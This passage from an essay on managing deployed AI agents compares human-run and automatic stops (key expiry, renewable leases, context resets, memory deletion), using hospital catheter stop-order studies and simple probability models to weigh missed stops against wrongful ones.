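Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a theft of this kind. Salesloft Drift is a marketing service that connects an AI chat agent to customers' accounts in Salesforce and other systems. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repository between March and June 2025, then into the servers that ran Drift, and stole the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. In August they used the tokens to reach data at more than 700 organizations. The requests looked normal because the tokens were valid.

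Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, blames tokens that had been valid for months and recommends short-lived ones. Short lifetimes would have made old copies useless, but they might not have stopped these attackers, who could also have taken refresh tokens, or copied new tokens for as long as they had access to the servers. The case is also weaker evidence about forgetting than Kolhe suggests, because the service was still in use and at least some of the stolen tokens presumably belonged to connections that customers wanted.

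According to a figure that Kolhe takes from OWASP, a software security organization, credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them. This figure is more relevant to forgotten agents, but Kolhe doesn't explain how OWASP measured it, and an average could hide a large difference between keys that someone revokes the next day and keys that last for years.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key but doesn't limit what the thief can do in that time. Mascellino links to a report that attackers stole a key from METR, which evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 of AI credits. A spending limit might have helped more than a shorter key lifetime. Another protection is to tie a token to its holder. DPoP, a protocol NIST mentions, requires a program that presents a token to prove that it also has a matching secret key, so a copy of the token alone is useless.

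### Disabled and untested timers

People switch off timers that get in their way. The driver who overrides a fuel depot's overfill protection does it to finish a delivery. The retailer's support manager has customers waiting, and if the lease has already stopped a useful agent once, she may ask for a ten-year lease. It is normal for people to disagree about the right length. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, which concerns computing services for scientists, notes that users, operators and security experts have different opinions on how long tokens should last.

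Even a sensible override can become permanent. Suppose the retailer turns off the lease in November so that it can't stop the agent during the Christmas rush. Someone has to turn it back on in January. By then the rush is over, the agent is working and nothing on the screen shows that the lease is off, so people can easily forget this step for the same reasons they forget to revoke a key. The retailer could avoid the problem by replacing the "off" setting with an extension to a stated date. If an engineer extended the lease to 10 January, the normal lease would resume after that date without her having to do anything.

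A timer can also break without anyone switching it off. The stop command may use an old name for the agent's process, or the account that revokes the agent's keys may have lost permission to do so. As long as the owner keeps renewing the lease on time, the timer never reaches the shutdown step, so nobody discovers the fault.

Regular tests shorten the time an automatic stop stays broken. For example, if a stop broke on average once every two years and any fault found by a test was repaired immediately, the stop would be broken about 20% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests.

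The test has to check the result, as with web certificates. The retailer could run a small dummy agent with its own key and a one-day lease that nobody renews. Two days after the lease ends, when the grace period is over, a separate program would try to start a session and use the key. If either attempt succeeds, the stop has failed, even if its log records a successful stop.

### Why people stop checking

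People have little reason to check a timer that works well. In the electronic prescribing experiment, people missed more dangers when an alert failed to appear than when they had no alert system, which shows how strongly people can rely on automation. The participants were medical students in the last two years of their degrees. They had been told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screens.

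The students also relied on false alerts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, they failed to prescribe a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases when an alert wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% when they had no alerts. If a watchdog mistakenly reports a healthy agent as stuck, an engineer might likewise end a session that was going well.

More accurate automation doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The paper cites research in which people relied more on highly accurate systems, so they were less likely to notice the rare failure. Earlier attempts to reduce the problem, including training, prompts to check and deliberate exposure to failures, had little success.

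The students were working on a simulation in which mistakes harmed nobody, and most had little experience of prescribing. They also had to read the list that included the dangerous drug, while nobody may have any reason to look at the age of an agent's session. For that reason, the retailer's engineer may be worse at noticing a missed restart than the students were at noticing the drug.

The retailer could have each restart send a confirmation to a separate watchdog program, which alerts the duty engineer if the confirmation is late. That would be better than telling her to stay alert, which didn't work in the experiment. The watchdog could break too, so a person still has to check it, but she would have one simple thing to check instead of thirty agents.

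### Setup, renewal and testing

With an interlock, the engineer no longer has to remember to stop the agent, but someone still has to set up the mechanism, renew what the company wants to keep, and test that the rest ends.

| Task | If someone forgets it | When anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The agent has no end date | Perhaps never |
| Renewal | A useful agent stops | Within hours or days |
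| Testing | A broken stop stays broken | When an agent should have stopped and didn't |

Forgetting to renew a lease is the least dangerous of these, because the agent's owner or users will notice that it has stopped. Forgetting to set one up is much worse. An engineer who builds an agent on a Friday afternoon wants to see it answer email first and add a lease later. The Cloud Security Alliance found that most companies had discovered agents they didn't know about, which suggests that many agents would never get a lease.

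The retailer can make this omission harder by attaching the lease to the credential. If the order system issues a key only with an owner's name and an end date, an engineer who skips the form gets no key, and her agent can't look up orders. This doesn't cover outside services that issue permanent keys, unless the agent reaches them through a program that the retailer controls and that applies the lease.

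Testing is the hardest part to keep up because skipping a test, like skipping the Monday reset, has no immediate effect. Software can run the dummy agent every week, but someone has to notice when the test fails or doesn't run. At the Monday handover, the retailer could show the date of the last successful test on the screen next to the session's age, and have the incoming engineer write down that date.

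## Comparing human and automatic resets, with numbers

No published trial appears to have compared resets by people with resets by software, but hospitals have tested a similar choice with urinary catheters, the tubes that drain the bladder. Staff often insert one for a reason that lasts only a few days, such as an operation, and somebody then has to decide to remove it. Until then it keeps working and needs little attention, much like a key that still works after its agent is gone. The risk of infection grows the longer the catheter stays in. Mass General reports, from a study of 61,047 catheterizations, that 12% of patients who have a catheter for 30 days will develop a urinary tract infection.

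### Catheters that doctors don't know about

At four university-affiliated hospitals, researchers gave doctors and medical students a list of their own patients, asked which ones had a catheter the previous afternoon, and compared the answers with their own examinations of the patients. Of 469 patients, 117 had a catheter, and the doctors and students responsible for them were unaware of it 28% of the time. The figure was 21% for students and 38% for attending physicians, the most senior doctors, though that trend may just be within the range of chance.

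The researchers judged 31% of the catheters inappropriate. Doctors and students were unaware of these 41% of the time and, by the same counts, unaware of the justified ones 21% of the time. Staff probably remember a catheter because they are using it, for example to measure urine every hour, while nothing reminds them of an unneeded one. Similarly, somebody will mention the retailer's agent most days while customers depend on it, but nobody has a reason to once they stop.

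Some of these doctors may never have known about the catheter, so the figures don't measure forgetting alone. In Today's Hospitalist's *Putting catheters on a clock*, a researcher says catheters often go in without a doctor's order. Central venous catheters, which go into a large vein, are harder to overlook, but doctors were still unaware of them in about 20% of cases, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Do clinicians know which of their patients have central venous catheters*. There too, trainees were aware of the catheters more often than attending physicians.

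### Reminders and stop orders

Hospitals have tried two main remedies. A reminder prompts a doctor or nurse to review the catheter, which stays in if nobody responds. Jennifer Meddings explains in Healthcare Innovation's *Intervening on Preventable Infections with IT* that with a stop order, the catheter comes out unless the doctor wants to keep it.

Pooled studies favor using either catheter reminders or stop orders. *Systematic review and meta-analysis* (2010), which covers 14 articles on these methods, reports 52% fewer infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. Patients had a catheter for 2.61 fewer days on average, a fall of 37%, and staff had to put catheters back about as often as before. An update, *Reducing unnecessary urinary catheter use and other strategies* (Meddings, Rogers and colleagues, 2013), reports a 53% fall in infections. Five of the studies also tried to stop staff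 from inserting unnecessary catheters, so reminders and stop orders may not account for the whole reduction.

The reviews don't show which remedy works better. In both, stop orders shortened catheter use by a statistically significant amount and reminders did not. This doesn't show that only stop orders work, because the estimated effect of reminders was about four times as large (1.54 standard deviations against 0.37 in the update), though far less certain.

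A randomized trial of 692 patients in three Ontario hospitals compared usual care with stop orders, which were prewritten orders to remove a patient's catheter if the patient no longer met set criteria. Stop orders cut catheter use by 1.34 days, but 19.0% of these patients developed an infection, compared with 20.2% under usual care. Staff reinserted catheters in 8.6% of patients with stop orders and 7.0% of those under usual care. The trial was too small to rule out that stop orders reduced or increased infections by a third, or to show whether they led to more reinsertions.

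*Reducing urinary catheter use using an electronic reminder system in hospitalized patients* (Mitchell, Northcote and colleagues, 2019) tested a reminder that meets most of Reason's criteria. A tag on the catheter bag flashed green for 24 hours, then flashed red at a faster rate to prompt the nurse to reassess the catheter. Nurses couldn't alter the cycle. Ten wards of an Australian hospital started using the tags in random order, and the trial covered 1,167 patients. Overall, the tag made no measurable difference to how soon catheters were removed.

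Outside intensive care, the average fell from 5.00 days to 3.84. This result comes from a subgroup of a trial that found no overall effect, so it needs repeating, but the nurses' ratings make it plausible. On a scale from 1 to 5, nurses outside intensive care rated the tag's help in reminding them to check at 3.76 on average, while intensive care nurses rated it at 2.26. Intensive care patients more often need a catheter for longer than a day, so the red light there may often have been a false alarm.

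### When a doctor renews the order

One academic medical center introduced its measures in four phases between 2011 and 2015: training, electronic tracking, an alert, and finally catheter orders that expired automatically. Infections fell 82%, from 9.06 to 1.65 per 10,000 patient-days, and the reinsertion rate fell slightly too. But days of catheter use fell by only 28%, so something other than earlier removal must explain much of the improvement. Part of it may be due to a change in counting, because in 2015 the US surveillance system stopped counting yeast and raised the number of bacteria needed to record an infection (Patel, Advani and colleagues, 2023, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*).

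A much larger trial, run by Columbia University at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, should give a clearer answer. Its 79,369 patients had catheter orders that either expired after 48 hours unless someone acted or had no expiry. MedPath's *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections* lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

In April 2023 the hospitals ended the random assignment and gave every new short-term catheter order a two-day limit. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Executing Strategic Change* describes a case in which the limit didn't help. An 88-year-old woman with heart failure had a catheter so staff could closely measure her urine output while she was critically ill. By the fourth day she had improved and moved to an ordinary ward, and the order expired. A doctor renewed it without changing the stated reason. She developed an infection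 and went home on antibiotics.

The campus in this account recorded 14 infections in the three months before the change and 18 in the seven months after it, so the monthly average fell from 4.7 to 2.6. Monthly days of catheter use fell by only about 5%. In March the hospital also introduced a new procedure for patients who couldn't urinate, and in July it introduced a new rule for taking urine samples. The numbers are too small to separate the effects of these two measures from the effect of the original change.

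Early removal also has a drawback. *Strategies for the removal of short-term indwelling urethral catheters in adults* (2021) reviewed 99 trials, with 12,241 participants, that compared ways of timing removal. *Current Approaches on Nurse-Performed Interventions to Prevent Healthcare-Acquired Infections* summarizes the review as finding fewer infections when staff removed catheters sooner, but the review itself also reports that more people may then need a catheter put back. As a compromise, Patel and colleagues recommend that staff in US hospitals review each catheter regularly, usually every day. They suggest that one way to ensure this is an order that expires unless someone checks the reason for the catheter and renews it.

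### How far catheters resemble agents

Catheters and agents are both introduced for a temporary purpose and stay in use by default, and several people could end that use but no particular person has to. The hospital evidence therefore suggests that the people responsible for agents will often not know which ones are still running, especially those that are no longer useful. It also suggests that an expiry date will shorten unneeded use, though perhaps without measurably reducing harm.

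The details of the hospital comparison apply less well to agents. A stop order only ends the permission for a catheter, and a nurse still has to remove it, whereas software can disable a key directly. Automatic stops should therefore be more effective for agents than for catheters. Reinserting a catheter is unpleasant for the patient, while reissuing a key may take a few minutes. Hospital staff also see their patients every day, and most patients leave within days or weeks. An unused key could go unnoticed for years, so the hospitals' 28% may well be too low for agents.

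A company can't use the catheter studies to predict how many stale sessions or leftover keys it will have, because the number depends on how many agents it has, how often it resets them and how often people forget. Simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate.

### The average age of a session

Suppose a reset is due every *T* days, and the engineer misses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average she completes a fraction 1 − *p* of them, so the mean gap between resets is:

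mean gap = *T* / (1 − *p*)

The age of a session at a random moment has two parts. The last due date was *T*/2 days ago on average. If she missed that reset, the session is older by *T* days, and by another *T* for each miss immediately before it. The expected number of misses in a row is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*). Therefore:

mean age = *T*/2 + *Tp*/(1 − *p*) = *T*(1 + *p*) / (2(1 − *p*))

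With a weekly reset, a session is more than two weeks old only if the engineer has missed the last two resets, which has probability *p*².

| Chance of missing each reset | Mean gap | Mean age | Time spent more than two weeks old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 days | 3.5 days | 0% |
| 1% | 7.1 days | 3.6 days | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7.8 days | 4.3 days | 1% |
| 50% | 14.0 days | 10.5 days | 25% |

The difference between a perfect timer and an engineer who forgets one Monday in ten is less than a day of average age. The interval matters more. Someone who was supposed to reset the agent every day and forgot half the time would keep the average age at 1.5 days, less than half of what a perfect weekly timer achieves. So if the retailer wants fresher sessions, it would gain more from scheduling resets more often than from making the weekly one more reliable. (Whether fresher sessions are better is a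 separate matter, since resets did substantial harm to the strongest runs that Xu and colleagues tested.)

### Two hundred agents

A small chance of missing each reset matters more in a company with many agents. If engineers reset 200 agents every week and miss 1% of the resets, which is the nuclear handbook's estimate for infrequent scheduled tasks, they miss two a week on average. The chance that they miss at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, even though they are doing very well.

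The next weekly reset usually makes up for a missed one, but a key that nobody revokes keeps working. Suppose the company retires five agents a week, each with one key, and engineers forget to revoke 10% of the keys. After a year, 5 × 52 × 0.1 = 26 retired agents still have working keys, and the number grows by one every two weeks.

Engineers forget an average of half a key a week. If every key expires within 30 days of its agent's retirement, the expected number of forgotten keys that still work never exceeds 0.5 × 30/7, or about two. The number would be closer to one if the keys had an average of 15 days left when the agents retired. This assumes that nothing renews a retired agent's keys.

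A company without expiry could also use regular audits. If someone checked every key once a quarter and found all the leftovers, the number of leftover keys would climb from zero to about six and then return to zero, averaging about three. That is nearly as good as expiry, and it works with outside services that issue only permanent keys. But people can also forget an audit, and if they do, the leftovers climb to 13 before the next one.

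When permissions expire unless renewed, forgetting stops a working agent instead of leaving an unneeded key active. If owners must renew 200 agents' leases every month and forget 1% of them, about two working agents stop each month, or 24 a year. If each is back within four hours, the company loses at most 96 agent-hours in the year. The 26 keys left over without expiry are similar in number, but they accumulate. An average of 13 exist at any time during the year, which adds up to about 13 years of unneeded access.

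Losing a support agent for an hour may still do more damage than leaving a spare key in place for an hour if nobody has copied it. Companies should use longer leases or more warnings for agents that handle urgent work. If a deputy can also renew and independently forgets 1% of the time, both people forget once in 10,000 renewals, which would mean about one wrongful stop every four years across the 200 agents. Wrongful stops would be more frequent in practice, because whatever distracts the owner may also distract the deputy.

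### Omissions that come in runs

The same problem affects all the calculations above that treat omissions as independent. If an engineer forgets one reset because a phone call interrupts her, she is hardly more likely to forget the next. But after the retailer's rota ended in August, nobody was assigned to do any of the later resets.

Suppose a company does its weekly reset on time for 90 weeks and then misses ten in a row after a reorganization. It has missed 10% of its resets, and the mean gap between resets is still 7.8 days, but one gap lasts 77 days. The mean age of the session is about 7.4 days, compared with 4.3 if the misses were independent, and the session spends 9% of the time more than two weeks old, compared with 1%. A report covering the whole period would show 90% of resets completed in both cases, so the company should also track the age of its oldest session.

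Omissions also cluster across agents. Suppose 20 engineers look after ten agents each, and an engineer who is ill or busy misses all ten resets. If each engineer has a 1% chance of this each week, the average is still two missed resets a week. The chance of at least one missed reset in a week falls from 87% to 18%, but any week with a missed reset now has at least ten. If omissions were independent, ten or more would happen in the same week less than once in 20,000 weeks.

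Hospital data provide some evidence that failures cluster in this way. In *Prevalence and appropriateness of indwelling urinary catheters in Japanese hospital wards*, independent observers judged 63% of catheter-days appropriate overall, but the figure ranged from 17% to 81% between hospitals. Chance would be unlikely to produce such a range if every doctor had the same probability of leaving a catheter in. The hospitals may have differed in their patients, their local habits, or both.

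In interviews for *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators*, intensive care nurses in Saudi Arabia said they delayed removing catheters until a doctor agreed, even where the hospital's protocol allowed them to act alone, because they wanted to avoid conflict. Reminding them and their colleagues would change little, because they already remember the catheter. Similarly, a team of engineers might each suspect that an agent is useless but leave it running until the manager who commissioned it agrees to stop it.

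Automatic mechanisms fail together too. If one scheduler restarts all 200 agents and doesn't run in one week out of a hundred, the average is again two missed resets a week, but all 200 happen in the same week. If the company issued all its keys on the same day, they will also expire together, so a broken renewal program could stop every agent at once. Spreading the expiry dates over the month would leave time to repair the program after the first few failures.

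Expiry does limit the damage from one kind of shared cause. Suppose the company's retirement checklist leaves out one system, so engineers miss its key every time. At five retirements a week, 260 leftover keys would build up in a year without expiry. With 30-day expiry, the number would level off at about 21, however long the mistake lasted.

### Renewing out of habit

A lease that a person has to renew combines an automatic stop with human judgment, but it works only if the person actually considers whether to renew it. The doctor who renewed the 88-year-old patient's catheter order apparently did so without reconsidering it.

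The formula for missed resets also applies here. Let *q* be the probability that an owner renews the lease of an agent that nobody needs. Each renewal keeps the agent running for one more lease, just as each missed reset extends a session by one week. With 30-day leases, an unneeded agent keeps running for an average of 30(1 + *q*) / (2(1 − *q*)) days.

| Chance of renewing an unneeded agent | Average time it keeps running | Unneeded agents running at once |
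|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 days | 11 |
| 50% | 45 days | 32 |
| 90% | 285 days | 204 |

The last column assumes that five agents a week stop being needed and that only the lease stops them. If owners renewed without thinking nine times out of ten, the company would end up with about as many unneeded agents as needed ones. Shortening the lease to a week would help if *q* stayed the same, but people who must answer four times as many requests will probably read each one less carefully. Below some length, a shorter lease would therefore keep unneeded agents running for longer.

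The retailer can estimate *q* from the agents it has retired. If an agent last did real work in March and its owner renewed the lease in April, May and June, the owner probably made those three renewals out of habit. A company that finds many such renewals should change the renewal question before it changes the length of the lease.

### Choosing a mechanism for each intervention

Whether to rely on people or software depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *M* be the harm when a stop doesn't happen and *W* the harm when software stops something that should have continued. If people miss a stop with probability *p*, software misses it with probability *e*, and software makes a wrongful stop with probability *w*, the interlock does less harm when:

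(*p* − *e*) × *M* > *w* × *W*

Suppose that people miss 10% of stops, software misses 1%, and 5% of automatic stops are wrongful. The interlock is then better as long as a missed stop does at least 0.56 times as much harm as a wrongful one (0.05/0.09). This calculation can slightly understate what a careful engineer contributes, because it leaves out the value of anything they notice while doing the job, or overstate it, because it leaves out wrongful stops by people.

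| Intervention | Harm of a missed stop | Harm of a wrongful stop | Need for judgment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential revocation | Access stays open, unseen, for an unlimited time | Queries fail until someone issues a new key | Low | Interlock |
| Shutdown | An unneeded agent keeps running | Useful work stops, and users notice | Moderate: does anyone still need it? | Mix: a lease that a person renews |
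| Context clearing | A session gets a week older | The agent loses good work or leaves a task half done | Moderate: is the session healthy? | Ritual for a few agents, mix for many |
| Memory wiping | False notes or personal details remain | The agent loses useful knowledge, perhaps for good | High | Ritual |

Credentials are the clearest case for an interlock. It takes little judgment to see that a retired agent should have no access, and a wrongful stop is easy to notice and reverse. Software's main advantage here is in the worst case rather than the average, because keys expire even if nobody revokes them. A diligent engineer might revoke 99% of keys by hand, but the one she misses can last for ten years, and if she leaves without a successor, so can all the later ones.

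She should still revoke the keys by hand on the day she retires the agent, since waiting for expiry would leave them valid for up to a month. The interlock is a backup for the keys she forgets. Its main weakness is that companies don't control every key. According to Today's Hospitalist, hospitals can enforce stop orders for antibiotics because they control how drugs are distributed, whereas anyone can take a catheter from a shelf. Similarly, the retailer can enforce expiry on keys from its own order system, but not on a permanent key that an engineer got from a courier's website. It needs the quarterly audit for those.

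Shutdown needs more judgment because software can't easily tell whether an agent's work matters to anyone. Human renewal makes sense here, even though it causes two wrongful stops a month in the 200-agent company. If stopping an agent would do serious harm, as with one that watches for safety alarms, the better default may be to keep it running and send an unanswered renewal request to a manager. Forgotten agents are then no longer guaranteed to stop, so the retailer should allow this only for a short list of named agents.

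Human resets compare best with automatic ones when the task is clearing context. Perfect timing would lower the context's average age by less than a day, and a fixed timer clears healthy sessions as well as bad ones. An engineer at the Monday handover also checks twenty refunds and asks whether the company still needs the agent, which takes a few minutes and may be more useful than the reset. If the retailer had only its one support agent, replacing the handover with a timer could easily make things worse.

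With 200 agents, the same checks would take more than 30 hours a week at ten minutes each. At that scale, software should reset each agent on a timer, at an hour when the agent is usually idle, and engineers should look closely at a few sessions before they are cleared. The timer should skip any agent that hasn't benefited from resets in tests.

Memory wiping is the one intervention that software shouldn't start by itself while an agent is in use. If a wrongful deletion does 20 times as much harm as a missed one, the left side of the inequality is 0.09 in the example above and the right side is 1.0, so the interlock is by far the worse choice. Someone has to read the notes to know which are false. The exception is information with a known end date, such as a customer's address that the retailer has promised to delete after a year. Software can remove this on schedule if the agent stores it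 separately from its other notes.

Automatic deletion makes more sense once an agent is retired, because the agent no longer needs its memory and the engineer may forget to delete it. The retailer could have software lock the files when the lease ends, delete them 90 days later, and notify the owner both times. This would leave three months to copy the old notes on couriers if a successor needs them, and the files would still be deleted if everyone forgot about them.
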